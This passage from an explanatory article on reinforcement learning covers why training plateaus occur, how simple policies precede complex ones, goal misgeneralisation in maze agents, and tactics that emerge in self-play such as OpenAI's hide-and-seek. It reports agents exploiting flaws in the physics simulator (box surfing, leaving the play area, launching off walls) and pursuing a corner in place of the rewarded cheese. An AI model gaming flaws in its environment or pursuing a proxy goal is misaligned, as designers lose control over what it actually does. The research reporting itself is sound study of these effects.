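where L_max is the longest length and η is the size of each training step. The climb from 1% to 99% then takes at most about (L_max / η) times the new length, which is far shorter. If R is a fixed number such as 2 or 3, the exponent in the plateau length falls from C − 1 to at most CR/(C + R) − 1. With C = 6 and R = 3, for example, the plateau grows no faster than d, instead of d⁵.

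The gap matters because the gradient depends on the model's skill. If Δ is roughly the probability that the model takes a single step correctly, the gradient from problems of length L is proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), the same expression as for the chain of H choices. It is tiny when Δ is small, because the model rarely gets a whole solution right, and it shrinks again as Δ approaches 1, because there is little left to correct. The model learns first from short problems, and its attention keeps sharpening after its score on them levels off, which is hidden progress towards solving longer ones. If the gap is small, the longer problems begin to produce a gradient while the short ones still produce a strong one. If the gap is large, the model has to become almost perfect on the short problems first, and the last stretch takes very long because their gradient has nearly vanished by then.

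As a rough estimate, a model that solves short problems with probability p solves problems R times as long with probability p^R, assuming it takes each step equally well at both lengths. When it solves half the short problems, it already solves 12.5% of those three times as long, but fewer than 1% of those seven times as long. The difference is even larger in Huang and colleagues' model, because the attention layer has to choose from a longer list when the problem is longer.

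The experiments partly fit the theory. A small network trained on lengths 5, 15 and 45 together learned each length in turn, with short plateaus between them. One trained on lengths 5 and 35 stayed near zero on the longer problems throughout, even though 35 is shorter than 45. Language models learning to multiply showed a similar contrast between closely and widely spaced difficulties. But the run on lengths 5 and 35 ended before any jump, so it shows the plateau but not the sudden rise that should follow. The small network's task also used operations whose order makes no difference, a case the theorem excludes.

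Huang and colleagues also point out that their problems differ only in length, so a long problem needs the same skill as a short one, applied more times. Many games require skills that have little in common, so practising one may not help an agent learn the next and can even hinder it.

### Skills that get in each other's way

Schaul and colleagues showed that two skills can produce a plateau that neither would produce alone. In their smallest example, the agent sees one of two signals and has to answer each with a different action. The policy has one weight for each signal and a third that both share. Raising the shared weight makes the right answer to the first signal more probable and the right answer to the second less probable. If J₁ and J₂ are the probabilities of answering each signal correctly, the first changes at the speed

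dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂)

up to a constant rate. The first term is the formula for a single decision, doubled because two weights contribute to it. The second is the interference. Suppose J₁ is 0.05 and J₂ is 0.3. The second skill then improves at a speed of about 0.078, while the first gets worse at about 0.005. Training is making the agent better overall by sacrificing the skill it is worse at.

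Once the agent has mastered the second skill, J₂(1 − J₂) falls to almost zero and the interference stops. By then the agent is worse at the first skill than it was at the start of training, and its success probability is so low that it improves very slowly. So the learning curve rises, flattens and rises again. Schaul and colleagues named the effect after a diagram of these paths that looks a little like a ray fish.

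Plateaus arise when skills interfere with each other and the agent's performance on a skill determines how much data it gets for learning that skill. When the researchers removed the weight that the skills shared, the interference ended and most of the plateaus disappeared. When they kept the shared weight but supplied the right answers, as in supervised learning, there were no plateaus, because performing poorly on a skill no longer reduced the data for learning it. With eight skills, the learning curves looked like a staircase. The agent typically learned about three skills first and then the rest one by one. Each plateau was exponentially longer than the last, because the skills learned later had been suppressed for longer.

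This mechanism was worked out in very simple games, and its importance in large ones is uncertain. Schaul and colleagues suspect it occurs in Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to eat pellets, avoid ghosts and sometimes chase them, but they note that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no plateaus, even on complex tasks. They suggest testing for it by training a separate network for each skill on the same fixed data. If the stall disappears, interference was probably responsible.

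### What shortens a plateau

The usual remedies all give the agent something to learn from sooner. Reward shaping does this by rewarding steps on the way to the goal. In the chain of H choices, a separate reward for each right choice raises the speed of learning from about q^(H+1) to about q². With five choices and q = 0.1, learning is about 10,000 times faster. However, the designer has to know the steps. OpenAI's first creep-blocking agent learned the tactic from a shaped reward.

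A curriculum trains an agent on easier versions of a task first. In *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed when this helps, using an agent that must output a number close to a target. If the reward falls off gradually with distance, an agent that starts much further away needs only slightly longer to learn, and a curriculum adds little. If the reward is close to zero except near the target, training time grows exponentially with the square of the starting distance. By their formula, an agent that starts five target-widths away needs several hundred times as long as one three widths away. The best curricula in their simulations began with a wide target and narrowed it as the agent improved. A wide target is easy to hit, but if it stays wide, the agent learns little about where the centre is.

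Schaul and colleagues warn against curricula that favour whichever task the agent is currently learning fastest, since these give most of the training to the skill that is already improving and leave little for the others.

Exploration bonuses work without any knowledge of the route. The agent receives extra reward for trying things it has seldom tried. Weltevrede and colleagues describe a common form, in which the reward becomes

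R + β / √N

where N is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state and β sets the strength of the bonus. The hundredth try earns a tenth of the bonus for the first. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge would then have a reason to visit new parts of the room before it had ever touched the key.

### When more training does not help

In the one-decision model, every plateau eventually ends because dp/dt is always positive. Real agents can stay on a plateau forever, as the corridor with the coin and the chest shows. At the start of training, the agent reaches the chest in one episode in 52. Once early training has raised the probability of stepping left to 0.6 on every square, the agent reaches the chest in about one episode in three billion. More training makes reaching the chest even less likely, so the agent moves further from the better policy.

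Vastola and colleagues found the same trap when they penalised their agent for effort. The return then had two peaks, a higher one at the target and a lower one close to doing nothing. Agents that started near the lower peak stayed there permanently, which the researchers call quitting. A curriculum could prevent this by making the target wide enough at first to remove the lower peak, then narrowing it once the agent had moved far enough towards the target. If the target narrowed too early, the agent still quit. The model is very simple, with one action per episode and no value function, and the researchers expect that learning values would ease some of the difficulty.

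Training can also run out of budget long before a rare success has any effect. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a language model learning to fix software bugs trained stably but gained no new ability because it so rarely fixed one.

The one-decision model also holds the training rate r constant, but a network can lose some of its ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *AltNet* (2025) defines a network as having lost plasticity if further training improves it less effectively than it would improve a newly initialised one. In *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022) tested for this by training checkpoints of Atari agents to match arbitrary new targets for 50,000 steps each. Later checkpoints did modestly worse than earlier ones in most games.

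Rare rewards make the damage worse because an agent that scores nothing can predict its return perfectly by predicting zero for every screen, and a network trained on that task may stop distinguishing one screen from another. Lyle and colleagues saw this collapse in several agents playing Montezuma's Revenge. In a version of Pong with fewer rewards, one training run made no progress until its network had recovered from such a collapse. The researchers then added a set of extra outputs and trained them to stay close to their initial values, which preserves the network's early ability to tell screens apart. Scores on Montezuma's Revenge improved markedly, even for an agent that explored only by making random moves, so poor exploration is not the only reason agents fail at that game. The same change slowed learning in some other games, including Asteroids, though a wider network reduced the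 slowdown.

Researchers disagree about when agents lose plasticity. *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a gradual decline during training, but Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, found the loss most pronounced early in training. They trained agents on three simulated control tasks with added noise, and methods that preserve plasticity helped on the two harder ones. In the hardest noisy settings, though, unstable value estimates did more harm than lost plasticity. A common remedy is to reset part or all of the network during training and let it relearn, although *AltNet* notes that what causes the loss is still unknown.

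## Why simple policies come before complex ones

Rare success explains how long an agent may stay on a plateau, but it explains little about which policy the agent will have there. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) try to predict this with a second account of stagewise learning. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, they argue that learning favours simple policies while experience is scarce and complex ones once there is enough experience to justify them. A tactic whose benefit comes many steps later often depends on more of the situation than a simple reaction does, so on this account agents should tend to learn it later.

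### Measuring the complexity of a policy

A policy's complexity here means how precisely training must set the network's weights to produce it. Many different settings of the weights produce almost the same play, and a policy is simpler the more its weights can vary without harming that play.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, turned this idea into a number. They drew on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models such as neural networks, in which many settings of the weights can be equally good. Take a setting that no nearby setting improves on, and let V(c) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most c higher. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) gives the definition in one line. As the tolerance c shrinks towards zero,

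V(c) ~ c^λ

and the exponent λ (lambda) is the local learning coefficient. In reinforcement learning, regret takes the place of the loss.

Suppose a policy has a single weight w and its regret is w². The regret stays below c as long as w lies between −√c and √c, a range of length 2√c, so λ is ½. Adding a second weight that doesn't affect play leaves λ at ½, while one that matters as much as the first raises it to 1. A network with millions of weights can therefore have a small λ if most of them have little effect on the policy it has learned.

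The coefficients (λ) in Elliott and colleagues' experiment ranged from about 28 to 329. Making the tolerance 1% stricter leaves 75% of the acceptable settings at λ = 28 and 4% at λ = 329.

### The trade-off between regret and complexity

The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of a network's weights and updates these probabilities as episodes come in. Ordinary training instead adjusts a single network step by step. After n episodes, the Bayesian learner has multiplied each setting's initial probability by e^(−nG), where G is that setting's estimated regret.

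A policy's total probability is the sum over all the settings that produce roughly that policy. Settings whose regret is more than about 1/n above the policy's own contribute almost nothing, so the ones that count fill a volume of about n^(−λ). The total is therefore about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). Its negative logarithm is the free energy, and the learner prefers whichever policy has the lowest:

F ≈ nG + λ log n

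The first term is the cost of playing badly, and it grows in proportion to the number of episodes. The second is the cost of complexity, and it grows much more slowly. A simple policy with high regret can therefore win at first, but a better one overtakes it eventually. If the better policy has a coefficient higher by δλ and a regret lower by δG, the switch comes at a critical number of episodes n*, where

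n* / log n* = δλ / δG

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the better policy is more complex by 30 and has 0.05 less regret. The ratio of these differences is 600, and n* is about 5,100 episodes. If the regret gap is only 0.01, the ratio is 3,000 and n* is about 31,000, so a policy that is only slightly better takes many more episodes to replace the simpler one.

The switch is also abrupt. In the first example, a learner that has seen 10% fewer episodes than n* favours the simple policy by odds of several billion to one. At 10% more than n*, it favours the complex policy about as strongly, though nothing unusual happens in the episodes in between.

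The formula was already known for supervised learning. Elliott and colleagues proved a version for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions determine what data it sees. Their proof requires that no episode can return more than the best achievable average from the same starting state. This holds if the game contains no chance events and the network can represent the best policy. Policies on a plateau are not the best overall, and for them the result depends on a further condition that must be checked case by case.

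### The mouse and the cheese

Elliott and colleagues used a very small game to see whether ordinary training follows the same order. A mouse moves around an open 11-by-11 grid and earns +1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The cheese is on a random square in some episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The team trained a network with 15 convolutional layers using REINFORCE, with 9,600 episodes in each update and about 8,100 updates in a run. The game has only 14,520 possible states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

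The policy went through three main phases. The complexity figures come from 25 runs that differed only in their seed, with a discount factor of 0.98 and the cheese placed at random in 60% of episodes.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean complexity | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| Corner | Takes a shortest route to the corner, by way of the cheese where possible | 126 | 47 |
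| Cheese | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The drifting mouse ignores the board and keeps pushing up against the top wall, so it reaches the corner late. In the corner phase, it stops wasting moves and picks up any cheese that lies above it, to its left or both. But it never moves right or down, so it misses the cheese in about 71% of random placements. In the last phase, it goes wherever the cheese is. The team detected all three phases in 23 of the 25 runs. At each transition, the regret quickly dropped and the complexity estimate quickly rose, as the theory predicts.

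The team then varied the discount factor (0.97, 0.98 or 0.99) and the share of episodes with randomly placed cheese (40% to 70%), training 14 or 15 seeds for each of the 12 combinations. Agents in every setting reached the drift phase early, but how long it lasted depended strongly on the discount factor. A formula fitted to the results estimates that raising the factor from 0.98 to 0.99 delayed the corner phase by about 750 updates. The free energy formula also predicts a longer drift phase at higher discount factors. A drifting mouse usually reaches the corner in the end, and the delay reduces its return less when the discount factor is close to 1, so the regret gap is smaller and n* is larger.

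The effect of the share of random cheese is harder to explain. In Elliott and colleagues' fitted formula, the agent leaves the drift phase about 70 updates later for each extra ten percentage points. They had reasoned that moving the cheese more often should make the agent leave sooner, because drifting then loses more reward.

Some runs skipped the corner phase and went straight from drifting to seeking the cheese. Every run did this when the discount factor was 0.99 and the cheese was placed at random in 60% or 70% of episodes, but only some did when the discount factor was 0.98 and the placement was random in 70%. The theory allows for this if the corner policy reduces regret too little for its complexity. The free energy of the cheese policy then falls below that of drifting before the corner policy's does, so the corner policy never has the lowest free energy.

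None of the three policies gives up an immediate reward for a later one, so the experiment is evidence about the order in which agents learn simple and complex policies, but only indirect evidence about strategic behaviour.

### When the cheese is always in the corner

If the cheese never leaves the corner during training, going to the corner and going to the cheese earn the same return. The regret gap is zero, so n* is infinite and no amount of training favours the more complex policy of going to the cheese. *Patterning* (2026) states the general principle that, among solutions with equal loss, a Bayesian learner prefers the one with the lower local learning coefficient, which in this game is going to the corner.

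In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes, always placing the cheese in the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still navigated unfamiliar mazes competently, but it went to the empty corner. They call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal from the one that training rewarded. They suggested that an agent may learn the wrong goal because that goal is simpler or offers more frequent feedback.

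The problem does not show up in the return during training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a maze version of the game and varied how often the cheese left the corner. All the agents earned a high return when the cheese was in its usual place. Under standard training, though, they still favoured the corner over the cheese unless the cheese was elsewhere in at least about 10% of the training mazes. Langosco and colleagues had earlier studied CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin that is normally at the far right, and found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of levels made the agent pursue it much more reliably.

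The formula explains why rare exceptions have so little effect. In the open grid with a discount factor of 0.98, the corner policy loses an average of 0.62 in each episode with randomly placed cheese. The regret gap is 0.37 if 60% of episodes have randomly placed cheese, but only 0.006 if 1% do, and n* is then about 90 times larger.

Longer training should therefore help, but only slowly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in a second game, where the cheese usually sits on a dish and the agent may learn to seek the dish. When the cheese and dish were apart in one level in 1,000, standard training gradually corrected the mistake after 200 million steps. When they were apart less often, even 1.5 billion steps brought limited improvement. Replaying the levels on which the agent had the most regret, which increases the share of levels that expose the wrong goal, was more effective. In the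 maze with the corner, every version of this method succeeded when the cheese was outside the corner in only 1% of the original mazes.

An agent's "goal" can also be less definite than the word suggests. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' networks, which was trained with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network headed for the top-right corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

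### How far the theory describes real training

Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has established how their idealised learner relates to gradient training. They use the theory to predict the order of the phases and the rise in complexity, but not the timing. Their published figures show a large gap in timing between the two. Between the corner and cheese phases, complexity rises by 203 and regret falls by 0.37, which gives an n* of about 4,600 episodes, less than half the number in the first update. In the run they describe in detail, the mouse was still heading for the corner after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes.

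A mismatch of this size isn't surprising. The Bayesian learner takes into account all possible settings of the weights at once, while gradient training must reach a better policy through a series of small changes. The value of n* also depends on the units of reward. If the cheese were worth 10 points instead of 1, n* would fall by a factor of about 15, but training would hardly change, because the optimiser in these experiments, Adam, rescales its steps to suit the size of the gradients.

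The outcome of real training also depends on the order of events, which would make no difference to the idealised learner because it only adds up its evidence. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to fetch an object of one shape and colour in a maze, then trained most of them to fetch a different one. They then tested which object the agents chose from a pair. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that no longer earned a reward. When the two training objects shared a feature, reversing the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

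The complexity estimates are also open to doubt. To estimate λ, the team let the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint, measured the average rise in regret and multiplied it by 1,000, so an estimate of 329 means that regret rose by about 0.33. This is almost as much as the corner policy loses by ignoring the cheese, so the method tests changes well beyond the immediate neighbourhood specified in the definition of λ. Disturbing the weights can also raise regret further when a policy starts with low regret, which could account for part of the rise in estimated complexity from phase to phase.

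Elliott and colleagues tested whether their complexity estimate was only tracking regret. They rejected a linear relation between the two across the 23 runs with all three phases. They also repeated the estimate using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner and cheese policies are both perfect. The estimate was much noisier, but it still often jumped or changed direction at the transition. This suggests that it can detect internal changes that the score doesn't show, and might give early warning of them.

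Complexity also fell gradually during the last phase of every run, while the policy and its regret barely changed. The team explains this as training finding simpler ways to represent the same policy. This is consistent with a preference for low λ, but it means complexity can fall as well as rise during training. A single policy can also have different values of λ at different checkpoints, so λ measures the particular weights as much as the behaviour.

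### Simplicity or rare success?

The last plateau in the grid fits the rare-reward account just as well. Success is common there, since even a drifting mouse finds a cheese in the corner. But a mouse in the corner phase almost never moves right or down, so it is almost never rewarded for doing so. Both accounts predict a long plateau followed by a jump, and both predict that the mouse will leave the corner phase sooner if the cheese moves more often.

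An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues partly separates the two explanations. In the game with the dish, they varied how many layers of the network's input showed the dish's position, from one to six, while the cheese always had one. With six, standard training was much more likely to produce an agent that sought the dish. With one, standard training was fairly reliable even when the cheese and dish were seldom apart. Changing the input doesn't affect the rewards or how often the two objects are apart, so rare success alone gives no reason to expect a difference. The result favours an explanation based on what is easy for the network to represent. But the team compared agents at the end of training and did not measure λ or the length of any plateau.

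A more direct test would take two copies of a single checkpoint from the corner phase and add a different constant to each copy's outputs for "right" and "down", so that the first copy makes each of these moves once in 100 steps and the second once in 10,000. The two copies would play almost identically, and the policies available to them would have the same regret and complexity as before, so the free energy formula gives both the same n*. If rare success is the cause, the second copy should stay on the plateau far longer, about 100 times as long if the calculation for a single decision carries over.

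The reverse test would keep those probabilities fixed and make the cheese's position harder to read from the input. If simplicity matters, the plateau should last longer even though the mouse tries the unfamiliar moves just as often.

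## How learning opponents create pressure for new tactics

In the games considered so far, the best policy stays the same throughout training, and an agent that finds it has nothing left to learn. When the opponents are learning too, the best policy depends on how they currently play. When one side starts winning with a tactic, training pushes the other side towards whatever defeats it. Once the other side finds a counter, the first side needs a new tactic. The rules and the reward never change, but each side keeps facing new problems. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, because the competition produces a curriculum that nobody designed.

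Self-play, in which agents train against current or past copies of themselves, also eases the problem of rare success. A beginner would almost never beat an expert, but it can expect to win about half its games against a copy of itself. According to the formula for a single decision, an agent learns fastest when it succeeds half the time, over 600 times as fast as when it succeeds 1% of the time.

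### Six stages of hide-and-seek

In the best-known example, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2019), OpenAI researchers trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world. One to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, rooms, three to nine boxes and two ramps. An agent can move, grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers can't move and neither team earns a reward. After that, the hiders earn +1 while all of them are out of sight and −1 if a seeker sees any of them, and the seekers earn the opposite. Agents earn no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

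The agents went through up to six stages.

| Total episodes | Side that changed | New tactic | What stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Both | Seekers chase and hiders run away | – |
| About 25 million | Hiders | Push boxes together or against walls and lock them to make a shelter | Chasing |
| About 100 million | Seekers | Drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in | Building a shelter and ignoring the ramps |
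| About 110 million | Hiders | Take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building | Dragging a ramp to the shelter |
| About 380 million | Seekers | Bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter | Locking only the ramps |
| Later | Hiders | Lock all the spare boxes before building | Riding boxes |

Each tactic became worth learning only because of the one before it. The seekers had little use for a ramp until the hiders built shelters, and the hiders had no reason to lock ramps until the seekers used them.

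The hiders' response also depended on the tools available. In a simpler version of the game, with a single room in one corner, agents could not lock ramps, so the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and then blocked the doors with boxes.

The time between stages varied greatly. The hiders learned to defend against ramps within about 10 million episodes, perhaps because they could already drag and lock boxes and only had to do the same with ramps. The seekers then took another 270 million episodes to discover what the researchers call box surfing. A seeker has to drag a box to a ramp it can't move, climb the ramp, step onto the box, grab it, push itself along and jump into the shelter, and it gains nothing until it sees a hider. Random exploration seldom produces such a long sequence of actions. The researchers had expected ramp defence to be the last stage.

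Building a shelter is strategic by the definition used here, because it helps the hiders only after the preparation phase ends. But like digging the Breakout tunnel, it requires giving up hardly anything, since nothing the hiders do in that phase earns a reward.

Reward is not a reliable sign of these changes. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they began locking the boxes, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more.

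### What the sequence depended on

The agents needed a lot of data in each update to make this progression. The standard batch held 64,000 sequences of ten steps each. With that batch size and a network of 1.6 million weights, the agents reached ramp defence after 132.3 million episodes, which took 34 hours. This episode count is about 20% higher than the table implies, so the table's counts are only approximate. Larger batches reduced the hours because they required fewer updates, but they barely changed the number of episodes, as long as the batch held at least 32,000 sequences.

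Baker and colleagues write that runs with batch sizes of 16,000 and 8,000 never converged. OpenAI's web article on the experiment, *Emergent Tool Use*, makes the narrower claim that those runs did not reach ramp defence in the episodes allotted. They might have reached that stage with more training.

During training, the value function received information about the whole environment, including objects hidden from the agent whose return it was estimating. When the researchers limited it to what that agent could see, agents trained with the same amount of computation never progressed beyond using ramps.

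The worlds also had to vary for all six stages to appear. The researchers removed sources of randomness one at a time while keeping the batch size fixed. With random walls, all six stages appeared even in games between one hider and one seeker with seven boxes of fixed shape. Without walls, games with teams of varying size reached only four stages, and one-against-one games reached two. In some of those games, the hiders carried boxes as shields and never built a shelter. Walls may matter because they let a hider complete a shelter with fewer boxes.

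Baker and colleagues also trained agents without competition in a similar world, giving them only an exploration bonus. The agents moved boxes a lot when the bonus counted only box positions, but far less, and with no obvious purpose, when it counted everything they could observe. This supports the idea that opponents direct exploration towards useful tactics, although the amount of movement is a crude measure of useful behaviour.

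Small changes to the rules altered which tactics the agents learned and how long they took to learn them. In one variant, the seekers collected food and the hiders had to protect it. After about 70 billion samples of play, the hiders learned to push the seekers into a corner while the seekers couldn't move, and then trap them there with boxes. The researchers had expected the hiders to wall off the food. The game penalised hiders for standing near the outer walls after the preparation phase. They learned the tactic in half the time without this penalty, and took twice as long when it applied from the start of the game.

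### Exploiting the physics engine

Box surfing works because the simulation lets an agent push itself forward even when its feet are off the ground, and a box it is holding moves with it. Baker and colleagues also saw hiders leave the play area, shielding themselves with boxes. Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists two more exploits: hiders used the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, and seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at an angle that launched them into the air.

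Competition encourages such discoveries because agents are rewarded for using any flaw that helps their side win. Their opponents then have to respond to the flaw as if it were part of the game. The last two stages of hide-and-seek therefore resulted as much from an oversight by the designers as from the rules. Baker and colleagues doubt that this world would produce any further stages, because it allows only a limited range of strategies.

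### Did the agents learn general skills?

An agent that builds shelters might have learned to handle objects in general, or only to win this game. Baker and colleagues tested this with five new tasks in the same kind of world. They replaced the last layer of the trained network and compared its progress with two other networks, one trained only with an exploration bonus and one starting from random weights.

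| Test | What the agent has to do | Result for the hide-and-seek network |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall and predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the exploration network |
| Lock and return | Lock a box, then go back to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
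| Construction from blueprint | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as the random network, but slightly slower to learn |

The last result is the most surprising, because hiders build shelters in hide-and-seek. The researchers think this skill is so entangled with the rest of the hide-and-seek policy that further training can't easily separate it. They suggest that the agents improved on the other tasks by reusing the network's way of representing objects, which is easier than reusing a skill.

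The researchers also ran the tests on checkpoints from all six stages. Performance on lock and return improved at every stage and was 20% better in the last stage than in the first. The agents were excellent at counting objects in the first stage but then lost the ability. On the two construction tasks, checkpoints from before any tool use did about as well as later ones. A more advanced tactic in the game was therefore a poor predictor of the network's other abilities.

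### Capture the flag

Hide-and-seek agents kept their old tactics and added new ones, but agents in other games drop tactics as they train. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes DeepMind agents that played capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home. Each agent sees only its own view of the game, and almost every game takes place on a different map.

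Thirty agents trained together for about 450,000 games each. They were more likely to face opponents of similar skill, with an equal opponent about seven times as likely to be chosen as one the agent would beat 83% of the time. Weaker agents periodically copied stronger ones, with small random changes to their training settings.

Agents learned nothing when they were rewarded only for winning. A game lasted five minutes, or 4,500 decisions, and the discount factor was 0.99, so the final result had practically no weight at the start of a game. The agents therefore also received rewards for 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, and the copying process adjusted the size of each reward.

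To count the agents' behaviours, Jaderberg and colleagues recorded checkpoints playing 1,000 games against medium-strength scripted opponents. They cut the games into two-second clips and described each moment by 56 yes-or-no facts, such as whether a teammate was in the same room. A neural network compressed each clip into a short list of numbers, and a statistical method sorted the clips into 32 groups. The researchers then identified the behaviour in each group and counted how often it occurred.

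Camping at the enemy base, where an agent waits for the flag to reappear, emerged early. Following a teammate became very common around the middle of training and then almost disappeared. Defending the home base became common again towards the end. The mix of behaviours was closest to that of human players after about 200,000 games, less than halfway through training.

The scripted opponents were the same at every checkpoint, so these changes came from the agents' own policies. But the counts can't show that pressure from opponents caused the changes, because the rewards were changing too. The reward for picking up the enemy flag was large early in training and later shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for losing a flag both doubled. Jaderberg and colleagues link the return of home defence to the larger penalty.

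Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, examined one such change more directly in another capture-the-flag game. The reward began to swing when one team found a dominant strategy. Grupen altered the agents' internal estimates of where the flags and other players were and observed how much worse each agent played. The results showed that one member of the winning team defended its flag while the other attacked.

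### When self-play goes round in circles

Opponents can keep changing without getting better. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent training against a copy of itself that usually plays rock will learn to play paper. Against a copy that plays paper, it learns scissors, and then it learns rock again. Each new policy beats the last one, so comparing only successive checkpoints would suggest constant improvement, even though the agent has returned to its original strategy.

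Hide-and-seek seems to avoid this because agents can add new tactics without giving up old ones, whereas a rock-paper-scissors agent that learns to play paper has to give up rock. Hiders that lock the boxes still build shelters and lock the ramps, so they should do well against seekers from every earlier stage.

In a fully transitive game, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. A cycle is a chain of strategies in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that most games people play for enjoyment are shaped like a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents the amount of cycling at that skill level. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to almost everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another. It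 narrows again towards the top, because the strongest players have few weaknesses that depend on style.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist, using players that pass coded messages through their moves. Suppose each player can send n bits of information while both a win and a loss remain possible. Each of 2ⁿ strategies can then announce its own number, read its opponent's, and look up in a fixed table whether it should win or lose. The table can contain any pattern, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 such strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. No sensible player would use these strategies, but they show how long a game's cycles can be.

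Training against several opponents at once can keep an agent from cycling through the same strategies. Suppose B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, while a stronger strategy D beats all three. An agent that only has to beat its latest opponent can move from A to B to C and back to A forever. If it has to beat A, B and C together, none of those three strategies is enough, so it has to find D.

Czarnecki and colleagues tested this idea on nine real games. For most of the games, they used search programs of varying strength to generate about 1,000 players per game, including some that tried to lose. They started with a group of the weakest players and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the group on average. Small groups cycled among strategies in every game. Above a critical size, the groups reached the best players in almost all cases. In the Disc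 game, an artificial game made up of cycles, no group was large enough.

These experiments selected from existing players without training any, and 1,000 players are a tiny sample of the possible strategies. However, *JiangJun* (2023), a study of Chinese chess, found the same spinning-top shape in data from more than 10,000 online games between humans, with the most cycling among players of middling strength.

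The theory helps explain why only some projects need a large population. Search or human examples can start an agent high up the spinning top, where there are fewer styles to cover. AlphaGo Zero, which combined search with self-play, learned Go without a population of different agents. Hide-and-seek used neither search nor a population, but its random worlds may have helped, since Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that varied environments can serve the same purpose as varied opponents.

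Strong agents can still have weaknesses that their training opponents never exploited. Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional game testers play against a pair of trained agents that no longer learned. On one fixed map, the testers studied the agents' usual routes, drew maps and coordinated their attacks to avoid those routes. After six hours they could win consistently. When the map changed every game, they won only 25% of the time.

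### Language-model agents play hide-and-seek

*AgentGarten* (Chi, Miao and colleagues, October 2026) returns to hide-and-seek with agents based on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model that can interpret images. One hider prepares the scene and then hands over to one seeker. Each sees the world only through computer-generated images from its own point of view and acts by writing short Python programs. The agents learn through written "playbooks", one for each side, which start out empty. After every round of five games, each side reviews its own play and adds lessons to its playbook, which it can consult in later rounds.

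By round 4 (within 20 games), hiders were building shelters by moving panels to block entrances. By round 10 (within 50 games), seekers were carrying a ramp to an inner wall and using it to climb over. In one game, a seeker's first jump fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. Chi and colleagues report no ramp defence or box surfing.

In 2019, Baker and colleagues' agents needed about 25 million episodes to learn to build shelters and about 100 million to learn to use ramps. Chi and colleagues warn against treating the difference between those agents and GPT-6 Astra as a direct measure of learning efficiency. The 2019 network started with random weights and had to discover that moving a ramp could get it over a wall. GPT-6 Astra already had general knowledge of ramps and walls from its training and had to work out how to use them in this world. Its training data may also have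 included descriptions of OpenAI's 2019 experiment, in which case it could have recalled the tactics.

The settings differ in other ways too. The new agents had to work from images, which is harder than receiving the positions and speeds of visible objects directly, as OpenAI's agents did. But a single program can carry out a long series of movements, so fetching a ramp takes far fewer decisions. A written review can also identify why an attempt failed, whereas a policy-gradient method has to compare many attempts to learn which actions helped. Because the hider finishes before the seeker starts, neither has to react to the other's moves as they happen.

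The agents built shelters before they used ramps, as in 2019, but one recorded run doesn't establish that competition drove the change. The same procedure also improved performance in four other worlds where the agents had no opponent. In one, two cars that had to swap ends of a single-lane bridge cut their time from 71 seconds to 41 over four rounds. A seeker that faced a ready-made shelter from the first game might have learned to use the ramp just as quickly.

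## How to tell planning from a habit that looks like planning

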